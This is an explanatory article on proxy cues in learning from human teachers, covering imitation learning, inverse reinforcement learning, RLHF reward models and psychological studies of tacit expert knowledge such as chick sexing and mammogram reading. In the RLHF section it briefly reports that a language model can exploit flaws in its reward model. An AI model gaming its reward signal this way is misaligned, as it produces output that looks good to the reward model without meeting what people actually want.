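# When a human teacher and a learning agent perceive different things

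## Teachers, learners and the cues each relies on

People teach many AI systems by demonstrating a task, correcting the system's mistakes or judging its output, and a training procedure uses records of this teaching to shape the system's behaviour. The approach suits tasks that nobody can write down as a program but many people can judge, such as giving a helpful answer or identifying a dangerous mole. Its weakness is that the learner usually receives the teacher's judgements without the reasons for them, and properties other than the ones the teacher relied on may fit those judgements almost as well.

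Take a dermatologist who sorts photographs of moles by their borders. An irregular border gets the label "suspicious", a smooth one "harmless". A small ruler often lies beside the suspicious moles, because someone wanted to record their size. Suppose that 100 photographs divide up as follows (the numbers are fictitious and serve only as illustration):

| | Ruler in the picture | No ruler |
|---|---|---|
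| Irregular border, label "suspicious" | 49 | 1 |
| Smooth border, label "harmless" | 1 | 49 |

In 98 of the 100 photographs, the presence or absence of a ruler matches the label the dermatologist gives based on the mole's border. A model that relies only on whether a ruler is present will therefore score about 98% on new photographs from the same clinic, but it will label every mole harmless at a clinic whose photographs never include rulers.

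The example reflects a real clinical habit. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *CAMEO* that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions for reasons unrelated to how a lesion looks, and skin classifiers do pick up on the rulers.

A *cue* is a perceivable property of a situation that a person or system uses to decide. The dermatologist's cue is the border, and the model's is the ruler. The *intended concept* is the distinction the teacher wants the learner to draw, in both familiar and new situations. Here the distinction is between irregular and smooth borders, although the dermatologist ultimately cares about cancer, and the border is only a sign of it. A *proxy cue*, such as the ruler, occurs with the intended cue in the training cases but may not elsewhere. A *conflict case* is one in which the two cues lead to different answers.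 The table has two such cases, the irregular mole without a ruler and the smooth mole with one.

### What a learner computes from teaching

A *demonstration* is a recorded case of the teacher doing the task, such as a labelled photograph or a recording of a driver's steering alongside the view of the road. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides learning from demonstrations into two families.

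Behavioural cloning fits a *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to an action, so that its actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1980s, worked this way. Its network, which had a single hidden layer of five units, turned a 30-by-32 input image into a driving action, and the vehicle drove across North America. With the moles, the policy maps a photograph to a label, and training penalises every mismatch. A policy that uses the border has no mismatches, while one that uses the ruler has two. But a policy that uses the ruler and has memorised the two exceptions also has none, so a perfect score on the training photographs does not show that the policy uses the border.

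The other family is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the teacher's actions to infer a *reward function*, a score for how good the teacher considers each outcome. The learner looks for a reward function under which the teacher's behaviour is the best or nearly the best, and then for a policy that earns a high reward. This can help in new surroundings. Osa and colleagues cite a four-legged robot whose designers inferred a reward for footsteps from expert demonstrations. Because that reward depended on features of the terrain, the robot could plan its steps on different ground.

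How much does a demonstration narrow down the reward? Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to work this out. They treat whatever the teacher does as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and assume that better options are exponentially more likely:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

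The reward is $r$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the teacher picks the best option. The learner starts with a belief over possible rewards and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice the teacher makes.

Suppose the learner in the mole example is considering two possible rewards, one for labels that agree with the border and an equal one for labels that agree with the ruler. Suppose also that $\beta$ is such that the dermatologist gives the better label 95% of the time. In the 98 ordinary photographs, both rewards give the dermatologist's label a probability of 95%, so these photographs can't separate the two rewards, and ten thousand more like them wouldn't help. Only the two conflict cases provide evidence about the cue. In each one, the observed label has a probability of 95% under the border reward and 5% under the ruler reward, which favours the border by 19 to 1. Together, the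 two cases favour it by 361 to 1. If the teacher were careless and gave the better label only 75% of the time, the same two cases would favour the border by just 9 to 1, and a learner that began with a strong leaning towards the ruler could reasonably treat both labels as mistakes.

A *correction* is a teacher's change to something the learner has done or is doing. For example, the model labels a smooth mole "suspicious" because a ruler lies next to it, and the dermatologist changes the label to "harmless". The learner can add the corrected case to its demonstrations and copy it, or it can use the correction to infer a reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach and fits the reward so that the corrected version scores higher than the original.

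When a person pushes a robot arm, they move it at one moment, so the learner must also work out what whole movement they wanted. Jeon and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to bend the planned path smoothly through the new point, and this builds a guess about the teacher into the mathematics.

Corrections also cover different cases from demonstrations, because they depend on what the learner does. A model that relies only on the ruler makes mistakes only on conflict cases, so every correction gives evidence about which cue to use. But if two photographs in 100 are conflict cases, the dermatologist has to check 50, on average, to find each mistake.

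*Evaluative feedback* is a teacher's rating of, or choice between, things the learner has done. Metz and colleagues handle ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 by fitting a reward that predicts the number. Choices between two outputs are more common in the training of language models, where they drive *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard sequence. Developers first fine-tune a model on answers that people wrote, which is imitation from demonstrations. Next they ask people to choose between pairs of answers and fit a *reward model*, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

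$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. They include the penalty partly because the language model can exploit flaws in the reward model.

Only the difference $r(A) - r(B)$ enters the formula, so choices provide no information about a property that both answers share, and they can't be used to separate two properties that always differ together. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human preferences. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was right but also longer and more cautious, so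 a reward for correctness, length or caution would explain the choice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists the well-known bias towards length among the problems that RLHF can cause.

Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several training stages, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics. Developers often have another language model make the choices instead of a human teacher. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while a model's judgements are consistent but share systematic biases. If so, a proxy cue is a greater worry in an AI teacher than in a human one, because noise tends to average out over many judgements and a shared bias does not.

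Published results seem to conflict on which form of teaching is most informative. Jeon and colleagues use a toy world in which a robot must reach a goal near a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one around the rug to the one over it, the learner can rule out every reward under which walking on the rug is good, but it learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug also informs the learner about the goal, because the person could have shown a path that never reaches it but didn't. A correction falls in between, because it is informative about the rug but every corrected path still ends at the goal.

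*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), however, proves that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than either demonstrations or corrections. The two results are compatible because Jeon and colleagues weigh one comparison against one demonstration, whereas the proof allows comparisons between any two paths, including paths with different starting points. Demonstrations and corrections never compare paths with different starting points. So the form of the teaching matters less than the alternatives it rules out. If the available options never separate border from ruler, no form of teaching that relies on choices among them will.

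### Four ways for teacher and learner to differ

In the mole example, the dermatologist and the learner look at the same photograph, and the dermatologist knows which cue is being used. In other cases, at least one of these conditions often fails, and the remedy depends on which one.

The teacher may perceive something the learner does not. A dermatologist in a clinic sees the patient's other moles and may know that the one being examined has grown since the spring. The common ABCDE checklist covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and, since 2004, evolution over time, and the review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* adds the "ugly duckling" sign, a mole that looks unlike the patient's others. A single close-up shows neither growth nor the other moles, so if the dermatologist's labels depend on them, a model trained on close-ups has to reproduce those labels from whatever else the picture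 contains. Osa and colleagues give a robotics example in which a person walks around an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss. The robot learns to make the same detour when nothing is there, and more demonstrations of the same kind would only reinforce this behaviour.

The learner may also perceive things that the teacher doesn't, since a machine may record its surroundings more precisely and more often than a person can. If the dermatologist examines patients in person and an assistant takes the photographs, the pictures hold details that the dermatologist never saw. For example, Attia and Mukherjee note that the magnifying cameras dermatologists use darken the corners of the image. The shape of the dark ring varies from device to device, so it inadvertently identifies the clinic. If one clinic treats the more serious cases, the ring predicts the diagnosis, and a teacher who has never seen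 the ring can hardly warn the learner not to rely on it.

Sometimes the teacher and learner receive the same input but weigh it differently. In the original example, the dermatologist and the model can both see the lesion's border and the ruler, but the model relies entirely on the ruler, which the dermatologist ignores. Better sensors would not fix this, but more cases where the border and the ruler point to different diagnoses might.

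Finally, the cue a teacher reports may not be the cue the teacher uses. *First prospective study of the recognition process of melanoma in dermatological practice* (2005) tested this on 135 dermatologists in their daily work. The researchers recorded the doctors' immediate impressions and intuitive diagnoses for 4,036 moles and melanomas that were later removed. The impressions that best explained the diagnoses were the overall pattern and the comparison with the patient's other moles. Textbook criteria, including border irregularity, did not seem to play a major part. The sample leaves out moles that doctors chose not to remove, so the study cannot show how dermatologists dismiss ordinary ones. Still, it suggests that a dermatologist's report of looking at the border is not enough reason to build a border detector.

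A *tacit cue* is one that guides an expert's judgement but that the expert does not or cannot report. Skin doctors use tacit cues, as do other experts. The standard example is people who sort day-old chicks by sex.

These situations can also occur together. A dermatologist might say they judged a mole by its border when they actually compared it with the moles around it, and then give the model a close-up that shows a ruler but no other moles. The model would have neither the cue the dermatologist used nor a correct description of it, but it could still score well on that clinic's photographs by relying on the ruler.

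Two questions remain. When does a learner acquire the concept the teacher intended, so that it still draws the teacher's distinction in the clinic without rulers? And how can anyone detect that a model uses the wrong cue, when it scores 98% and a model that uses the right cue scores 100%?

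## What experts perceive but cannot report

If the dermatologist knows that the border is what matters, it would help to tell the people training the model that rulers are irrelevant and should be cropped out. A teacher who relies on a tacit cue can't give that kind of instruction, and the remedy depends on why. Sometimes nobody has asked. Some experts can point to the spot that matters but can't describe what they see there. Others have only an impression that something is wrong. And some confidently name a cue that they don't use. Psychologists and medical researchers have found examples of all four.

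### Knowledge that nobody asked for

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure at the University of Southern California. They then interviewed them using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out what an expert knows and decides at each point in a task. The researchers also used interviews with three other surgeons to help build a reference list of 46 steps, and checked what the teachers had told their students against it.

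On average, the teachers left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge (71%), 14 of the 27 actions (51%) and 3.6 of the 5 decisions (73%). They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. A student who watches a film of the operation can pick up some of the missing actions but can see much less of a decision, because the film shows only the option the surgeon took.

The experts could describe much of this knowledge with prompting. In the interviews, they described 20 of the 46 steps (44%) before the interviewer began to probe and 31 (66%) afterwards, though these percentages are rough because there were only three experts. They may perform some of the remaining 15 steps without being able to describe them. But the list came from other surgeons, so they may also do some of those steps differently or not at all. Training built on such interviews does seem to work. In the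 review *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, all five studies that tested trainees' procedural knowledge without a control group found an improvement, but such studies can't show that this training works better than ordinary teaching.

In work published in 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked expert nurses who care for premature babies to go back over real cases in which they had recognised early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer (2019), in *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, 36% of the cues behind the nurses' correct diagnoses appeared in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. These cues included poor muscle tone, swelling and what the nurses called "sick eyes". They were added to textbooks and training for nursing students after the nurses had put them into words.

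*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same kind of interview to ask 19 nurses from three hospitals about necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills between 20% and 40% of the babies who develop it. Nursing textbooks listed its signs, but often without separating early signs from late ones, and almost every early sign has a harmless explanation when it occurs alone. A slightly swollen belly, for example, may only mean an immature gut. The nurses checked the baby's chart for such an explanation and then watched for signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity. If two or more early bowel signs occurred together with signs of infection, they usually called a doctor. The knowledge missing from the textbooks was mainly about which signs matter in combination and in what order to expect them.

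This knowledge did not take decades to acquire. Militello expected the 14 highly experienced nurses to differ from the five with one to three years in intensive care, but found few differences. The less experienced group was small, and everyone in it had at least two years of nursing experience, which may be long enough to learn these strategies. Still, the result suggests that knowledge can be missing from textbooks simply because nobody has written it down.

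### Pointing without describing

Hatcheries want to separate male chicks from females on the day they hatch, because males will never lay eggs. The obvious differences, such as the rooster's comb, take about a month to appear, so professional chick sexers turn out the chick's vent and examine the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead, for about half a second. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% right.

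In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey reports that sexers often say they have no idea how they decide, and quotes one who said, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Some philosophers have taken an interest in the sexers because the sexers seem to have knowledge they cannot justify.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for the cue that distinguishes male chicks from females. Biederman, a psychologist, had tried and failed on and off for almost twenty years to tell the sexes apart in a published figure of chick genitals. Then a newspaper ran a story about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. The researchers watched Carlson work, then asked Carlson to circle the part of each picture in the figure that mattered. Carlson circled the bead. Now that they knew where to look, the researchers compared the beads and saw that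 the male's bulges, while the female's is flat or hollow. They drew this difference in outline, and Carlson agreed that it was the right one.

So the expert supplied the location and the researchers supplied most of the description, though some of the other sexers they interviewed already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

To test whether the outline was enough to tell the sexes apart, the researchers asked 36 students and academics who had never sexed a chick to judge the sex of the chicks in the figure's 18 pictures, nine of each sex. Half of them then spent about a minute reading instructions on how to find the bead and what shape to look for. All 36 judged the pictures again in a different order. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, also judged them.

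| | Average over the 18 pictures | Weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who got no instructions went from 59% to 54%, so a second look at the pictures was no help in itself.

The pictures handicapped the professionals, so the result doesn't show that a minute of reading is worth more than 24 years of practice. The pictures came from an article about rare and difficult types. Weighting them by how often each type occurs raises the professionals' score from 72% to 84%, which closes about half of the gap to their usual scores. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the rest of the gap comes from information lost in a photograph. With a live chick, a sexer can squeeze and release the bead and watch its shape change. In one picture of a female, the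 viewing angle made a hollow bead appear to bulge, and all five professionals called it a male. None of them had seen pictures of chick genitals before. The researchers also doubted that their trainees could match the professionals in a hatchery, where the work also requires skilled hands.

The pattern of mistakes is better evidence than the averages. For each picture, the researchers calculated the share of novices and the share of professionals who got it right. The correlation between the two was .21 before the instructions and .82 a minute later, after them, so the novices' scores accounted for 4% of the variation in the professionals' scores at first and 67% afterward. Novices who had learned to look at the outline now tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, as one would expect if the professionals were using the outline too. The exact values are unreliable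 because there were only 18 pictures and five professionals, but the change is large.

Before the instructions, the novices scored a little above chance, probably because they took a prominent bead to mean a male. Size is a proxy cue, since male beads are usually but not always larger. The novices did badly on the conflict cases, which were males with small beads and females with large, hollow ones. Nobody had told them whether their answers were right, and they relied on the most conspicuous property that seemed relevant, much as the mole classifier relies on the ruler.

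### An impression with nowhere to point

Radiologists who read mammograms sometimes say they know an image is abnormal as soon as it comes up, before they have found anything in it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested this claim by showing radiologists each mammogram for half a second and then replacing it with a white outline of the breasts. The radiologists rated how likely they would be to recall the patient for further tests and marked on the outline where they thought the abnormality was.

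Their ratings gave a *d′* of about 1. *d′* measures how well someone separates two kinds of case. It is the distance between the average ratings for each kind, in units of their spread, and zero means guessing. At a *d′* of 1, a radiologist shown one cancer case and one healthy case would rate the cancer case as more suspicious about 76% of the time. In an interview with the radio station WBUR (2016), the co-author Jeremy Wolfe gave a similar figure, about 75% correct. But the radiologists did no better than chance at marking the location.

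The radiologists didn't need to compare a woman's left and right breasts, which tend to look roughly alike when healthy. They still beat chance when the two breasts in an image came from different women, and when they saw only one. Dense breast tissue is a known risk factor, but it probably doesn't explain the result either, because ratings of density barely correlated with ratings of abnormality. When women had cancer in one breast, radiologists shown only the other, with no visible sign of disease, could still tell these women from healthy ones at better than chance. They could even do it, weakly, from a small square of tissue that contained no tumour (*d′* of 0.33 to 0.40). The signal was stronger in the fine detail of the image than in its broad shapes. Evans and colleagues suggest that experts learn some statistical property of the texture that extends across the whole breast, but they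 haven't identified it.

The impression may even come before any visible sign of disease. In *Detecting the "gist" of breast cancer in mammograms*, Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019) mixed scans taken three years before a cancer became visible with scans from women who stayed healthy. American radiologists, British radiologists and British radiographers all scored a *d′* of about 0.2 at telling the two apart. This corresponds to an area under the curve of about 0.54, slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. In a fourth experiment, which added scans with visible tumours, the group as a whole could no longer reliably pick out the early scans, although the six most experienced readers still could. The signal is too weak to support a diagnosis alone, and the researchers propose it only as an additional indicator of risk.

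These experiments are good evidence that radiologists use a cue they can't locate, but weaker evidence that they could never describe it. The radiologists had only half a second to examine each image, and the researchers didn't test whether they could pick out the right description of the texture from several options. No one could have scored such a test, because the researchers don't know what the cue is.

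The result complicates the search for proxy cues. Suppose a model trained on radiologists' labels bases its answer on tissue far from the tumour. The tissue may be a proxy cue like the ruler, as a developer might well assume, or it may contain something that the radiologists themselves respond to. Asking the radiologists would not settle which explanation is right.

An expert's overall impression can also fail in unfamiliar cases. Experienced bird-watchers identify distant birds by their "jizz", a general look that they can't break down into features. Horsey recounts how a group of them spotted a wader whose jizz none of them recognized. Word spread, and a crowd gathered to see the supposed rarity. When the bird came close, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

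### Confident reports of the wrong cue

How do people know whether to run forwards or backwards to catch a ball coming straight at them? The answer involves the angle of their gaze, and the mathematics is short. Suppose a ball leaves at eye height with horizontal speed $v$ and stays in the air for a time $T$. If we ignore air resistance, its height after a time $t$ is $\tfrac{g}{2}t(T-t)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing place is $v(T-t)$. For someone standing exactly at the landing place, the upward angle of gaze $\alpha$ satisfies

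$$\tan\alpha=\frac{\tfrac{g}{2}\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)}=\frac{g}{2v}\,t$$

When a ball is heading straight to a catcher, the tangent of the catcher's gaze angle grows at a constant rate until the ball arrives. The angle keeps rising too, but more and more slowly, even while the ball is on its way down. If the ball will fall short, the gaze rises and then drops. If it will fly overhead, the gaze rises faster and faster. A catcher therefore doesn't need to work out where the ball will land, and can simply run so that the tangent keeps growing steadily. Someone running forwards does this by speeding up when the growth slows and slowing down when it quickens.

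Chapman proposed this strategy in 1968, and *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) found that skilled catchers follow a version of it. The researchers filmed six catchers running for balls that a machine fired from 45 metres away. The catchers adjusted their speed so that the tangent of the angle barely accelerated. They reached the ball just as it came down, still running unless they had only a metre or two to cover. When the machine fired the ball higher, so that it took longer to travel a similar distance, the catchers ran more slowly instead of arriving early and waiting. The strategy predicts this, whereas someone who knew where the ball would land would have little reason to slow down. The strategy also works when air resistance bends the ball's path, unlike Chapman's equation.

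Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked what people can report about how they catch a ball. In their first experiment, 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games imagined catching a ball and explained how they would know which way to move. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, a physics student who was trying to work the problem out from first principles and got the details wrong. Some of the others put it down to "experience". The rest said that they watched for the highest point of the flight and ran forwards if it came too early. They can't have been doing this, because catchers start running before the ball reaches its highest point, and their gaze rises smoothly through that moment, so they can't tell when it has come.

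The second experiment tested whether people simply hadn't thought of the angle of gaze. The researchers explained it to 24 students and asked how it would change for a ball that fell short, a ball that flew overhead, and balls caught at knee height, at eye level and high above the head. Judges gave a full mark for an accurate description and half a mark for a partly accurate one. The key case is the ball caught at eye level, which produces the pattern that catchers try to maintain as they run. The students averaged 28% on it and did far better on the other four, with scores as high as 98%. Most said that their gaze would go up and then down when the ball was caught at eye level. They were as confident about this answer as about the rest, and those who played ball games at a high level did no better than those who rarely played.

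The high scores may not reflect any knowledge of catching either. Reed and colleagues suspect that people picture the flight from the side and assume that their gaze follows the ball up and down. This theory happens to give the right answer for a ball that falls short. When the ball is caught at eye level, the theory conflicts with people's experience, and they report what the theory predicts.

The third experiment made the task as easy as possible. Nine people chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze might move, once after imagining the throws and again immediately after each real one. They knew to pay attention to their gaze. For catches in front of the face, the average score was 44% after imagining the throws and 53% after the real ones. The researchers also filmed the throws and looked at each person's catch closest to eye level. In all nine, the angle of gaze had risen throughout.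 One person chose the right description, six said their gaze went up and then stayed constant, and two said it dropped sharply at the last moment.

The six were nearly right, because the angle does rise more slowly as the ball approaches. Reed and colleagues point out that catchers can use such changes to control their running at even steeper angles, so the visual system must detect them. That doesn't show that a person could consciously notice the change during a throw that lasted about a second. The two who reported a drop are a clearer case, since they had just experienced the opposite, but they are only two people.

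These experiments also bear on the interviews with surgeons and nurses. An interviewer who presses for more detail will get it, but some of it may be a plausible theory that the expert has never acted on. A nurse who remembers a baby's "sick eyes" may have noticed them first, or only after something else had made the nurse suspect illness. The interview records what the nurse believes. To test that belief, researchers need to compare it with what the nurse does, and the lens model is one tool for doing so.

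### Is any knowledge truly unreportable?

Some psychologists doubt that people act on information they can't report. Shanks and St. John reviewed the experiments available in 1994 and concluded that none had convincingly shown this. They set two conditions for a convincing demonstration. Under the *information criterion*, researchers must show that the information people fail to report is what controls their behaviour. Under the *sensitivity criterion*, researchers must have made every reasonable effort to elicit that information, for example by offering descriptions to choose from and by asking under conditions close to those of the task.

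The surgeons' omissions don't meet this test, and the researchers didn't intend them to. When prompted, the surgeons described another 11 steps, so their lessons to students were a poor measure of what they could describe. The mammogram studies don't meet the information criterion, because nobody has identified the cue.

Reed and colleagues designed their third experiment with the sensitivity criterion in mind, and they concede that it had some force. Scores for the eye-level catch were 28% when people described it from imagination and 53% when they picked a description right after catching a ball, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. So people know a little more than they volunteer. But the criterion was meant for people who keep quiet because they are unsure, whereas the students in the second experiment gave the wrong answer with confidence.

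Whether the ball-catching studies meet the information criterion is more open to argument. Catchers might be controlling some other quantity that changes with the angle of gaze, and they might be conscious of it. Reed and colleagues reply that no rival theory exists for balls coming straight at the catcher, and that theirs accounts for 99% of the variation in the data. They add that any rival quantity would have to rise and fall with the angle of gaze, so anyone conscious of it could easily work out what their gaze was doing. The first part of the reply is strong, but the second assumes that people draw the inferences available to them. A person might well have a clear feeling that a ball will drop short without ever connecting it to the direction of their eyes.

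Shanks and St. John also raised an objection about grammar. People speak their native language correctly without being able to state its rules, but the rules may exist in the brain only as something like the connection strengths of a neural network. Nobody could be expected to report those, so in their view being unable to state the rules doesn't count as unconscious knowledge. Reed and colleagues largely accept this description. They cite a small artificial network that McLeod and Maass evolved to intercept balls, which arrived at the same gaze strategy after about 50 generations, and they assume that people store the strategy in a similar form. But they asked their participants only which way their gaze had moved, and anyone can tell whether they are looking up or down. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call such a strategy "knowledge", which makes no difference to a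 teacher who can't state it.

Chick sexing is famous, but it is one of the weaker candidates for knowledge that nobody can express. The outline of the bead does well on the information criterion, since novices who used it made the same mistakes as the professionals. But the sensitivity criterion is whether anyone had tried to elicit the cue, and when two psychologists tried, they needed only a photocopied figure, a request to circle something and a sketch. The sexers had never had much reason to put the cue into words, because they had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. None recalled seeing a simple diagram of the difference between the sexes.

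Horsey argues that the feeling of just seeing the answer proves very little about how recognition works. Fluent readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance. Yet when experimenters asked people whether a word was a flower and then showed them "rows", they often said yes, which suggests that they had turned the letters into sounds without noticing and heard "rose". Horsey concludes that automatic recognition depends on separate cues even when it feels like a single impression. This is largely right for chick sexing, but it goes too far as a general rule, because the signal in the mammograms seems to be spread through the tissue, and nobody has found a separate feature to circle.

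Even with chicks, part of the skill has not yet been described. The sexers estimated that they took two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best. Several said they spent the extra years learning the different "types". One sexer counted 45 for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. In the rarest types, the usual outline doesn't show. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers recognise these birds by their resemblance to earlier ones, and suggest that an album of rare types, with the important features marked, would shorten the training. The one-minute rule covers the common chicks, but sexers still needed years of handling birds to gain the last few per cent of accuracy, which some hatcheries insisted on.

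## Working out an expert's cues from behaviour

Researchers can check an expert's account of which cues they use against the expert's decisions. Suppose a dermatologist claims to judge moles by their borders. The dermatologist rates how suspicious 200 moles look, and an assistant measures each mole's border, colour and diameter. If the ratings vary with colour but hardly with the border, the dermatologist's account is probably wrong. Psychologists have made comparisons like this since the 1950s, mostly within a framework called the *lens model*.

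### Two equations for the same cases

The lens model comes from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception. People can seldom directly observe what they want to know, such as whether a mole is cancerous, so they infer it from cues that are imperfectly related to it. Brunswik compared the cues to a lens between the person and the thing being judged.

*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kenneth Hammond applied the idea to clinical judgement in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

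That figure measures the psychologists' accuracy but doesn't explain it. To explain it, researchers use *judgement analysis*, which fits one equation to the judge's answers and another to the truth, with the same cues in both:

$$Y_s=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_{s,j}X_j+\varepsilon_s \qquad\qquad Y_e=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_{e,j}X_j+\varepsilon_e$$

The cues are $X_1$ to $X_k$, the judge's answer is $Y_s$ and the truth is $Y_e$. One regression for $Y_s$ and another for $Y_e$ find the weights $\beta$ that bring the weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to each, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains. For the moles, the border's weight in the regression for $Y_s$ measures how much the dermatologist's suspicion rises with an irregular border when the other measured cues stay the same, and its weight in the regression for $Y_e$ measures how much the risk of cancer rises.

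The lens model equation, which Tucker put into its standard form in 1964, breaks the judge's accuracy into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| $r_a$, achievement | Correlation between the judge's answers and the truth | 0.55 |
| $G$, matching | Correlation between the predictions of the two equations | 0.81 |
| $R_e$, predictability | Correlation between the truth and the equation fitted to it | 0.79 |
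| $R_s$, consistency | Correlation between the judge's answers and the equation fitted to them | 0.80 |
| $C$, unmodelled agreement | Correlation between the errors of the two equations | 0.05 |

The averages come from Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, which combines 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. The article published under the same title in 2008 covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks.

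The first part of the equation is the accuracy the judge gets from weighing the measured cues. With the average values, it is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80, or about 0.51. The second part is the accuracy from anything else, which is 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60, or about 0.02. The total is 0.53, a little below the average achievement of 0.55.

The equation holds exactly for a single judge but need not hold for averages, because the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages. For example, if $G$ and $R_s$ are both 1 in one task and both 0.6 in another, each averages 0.8, and the product of the averages is 0.64. But the products for the two tasks are 1 and 0.36, which average 0.68. In the real data, judges who matched the task better also tended to be more consistent, though this pattern was milder than in the example. Some studies also did not report every term, so the averages cover slightly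 different sets of tasks.

### Signs of a missing cue

The term $C$ matters most to anyone looking for a tacit cue. Suppose the researchers measure border, colour and diameter, but the dermatologist also knows which moles have grown since the spring. The dermatologist will rate the growing moles as more suspicious than the first equation predicts, and more of them will turn out to be cancerous than the second equation predicts. The two equations' errors therefore tend to go in the same direction, which makes $C$ positive.

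If the dermatologist is instead swayed by something useless, such as how worried the patient seems, the ratings also move away from the equation and $R_s$ falls. But the equation's errors in predicting the ratings no longer match its errors in predicting cancer, so $C$ stays near zero. $C$ can therefore reveal a missing cue only if the cue helps to predict the truth. Nor does a positive $C$ show that the cue is sound. In a clinic where rulers tend to appear beside dangerous moles, a dermatologist who relied on the ruler would also produce a positive $C$ if the equation left it out.

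A positive $C$ does not always mean a cue is missing. The neonatal nurses became alarmed when early bowel signs occurred with signs of infection. A weighted sum adds the effect of each sign separately, so it would miss some of the combination's significance even if the researchers had measured every sign.

Karelaia and Hogarth found an average $C$ of 0.13 in the 40 tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 in the 211 tasks where the researchers supplied the cue values. They take this as evidence that the judges who found their own cues used information the researchers had left out. That is plausible, but part of the gap arises because Karelaia and Hogarth set $C$ to zero for the many laboratory studies that didn't report it. This was reasonable, because the experimenters had generated the cases from the listed cues, so there was no other information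 to find.

The average was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Given the experts' other averages, the second part of the equation contributes about 0.06 of their total achievement of 0.49, so roughly an eighth of their accuracy came from something other than a weighted sum of the measured cues.

Researchers call $R_s$ consistency, but a low value can mean either that the judge answers identical cases differently or that the judge steadily uses something the equation lacks. Repeated cases can separate these explanations. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists an experiment by Levi in which nine nuclear medicine physicians judged 280 patient profiles, with 60 repeats. If a physician gives nearly the same answer both times but the equation still predicts those answers poorly, the researchers should look for another cue.

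### Why an equation can outperform the judge it copies

Once researchers have an equation for the judge's answers, they can use its predictions in place of the judge, which psychologists call *bootstrapping*. The equation's accuracy is $G\,R_e$, which averaged 0.64 in the working paper, compared with 0.55 for the judges.

It seems odd that a copy should be better than the original when it contains nothing except the judge's own weights. The reason is that people apply their weights unevenly. A dermatologist may rate the same mole differently before and after lunch, and the equation averages out such lapses. Subtracting the judge's accuracy from the equation's shows what the replacement gains and loses:

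$$G R_e - r_a = G R_e(1-R_s) - C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term on the right is the gain from perfect consistency, and the second is the loss of whatever the judge knew beyond the weighted cues. With the average values, the gain is 0.13 and the loss is 0.02.

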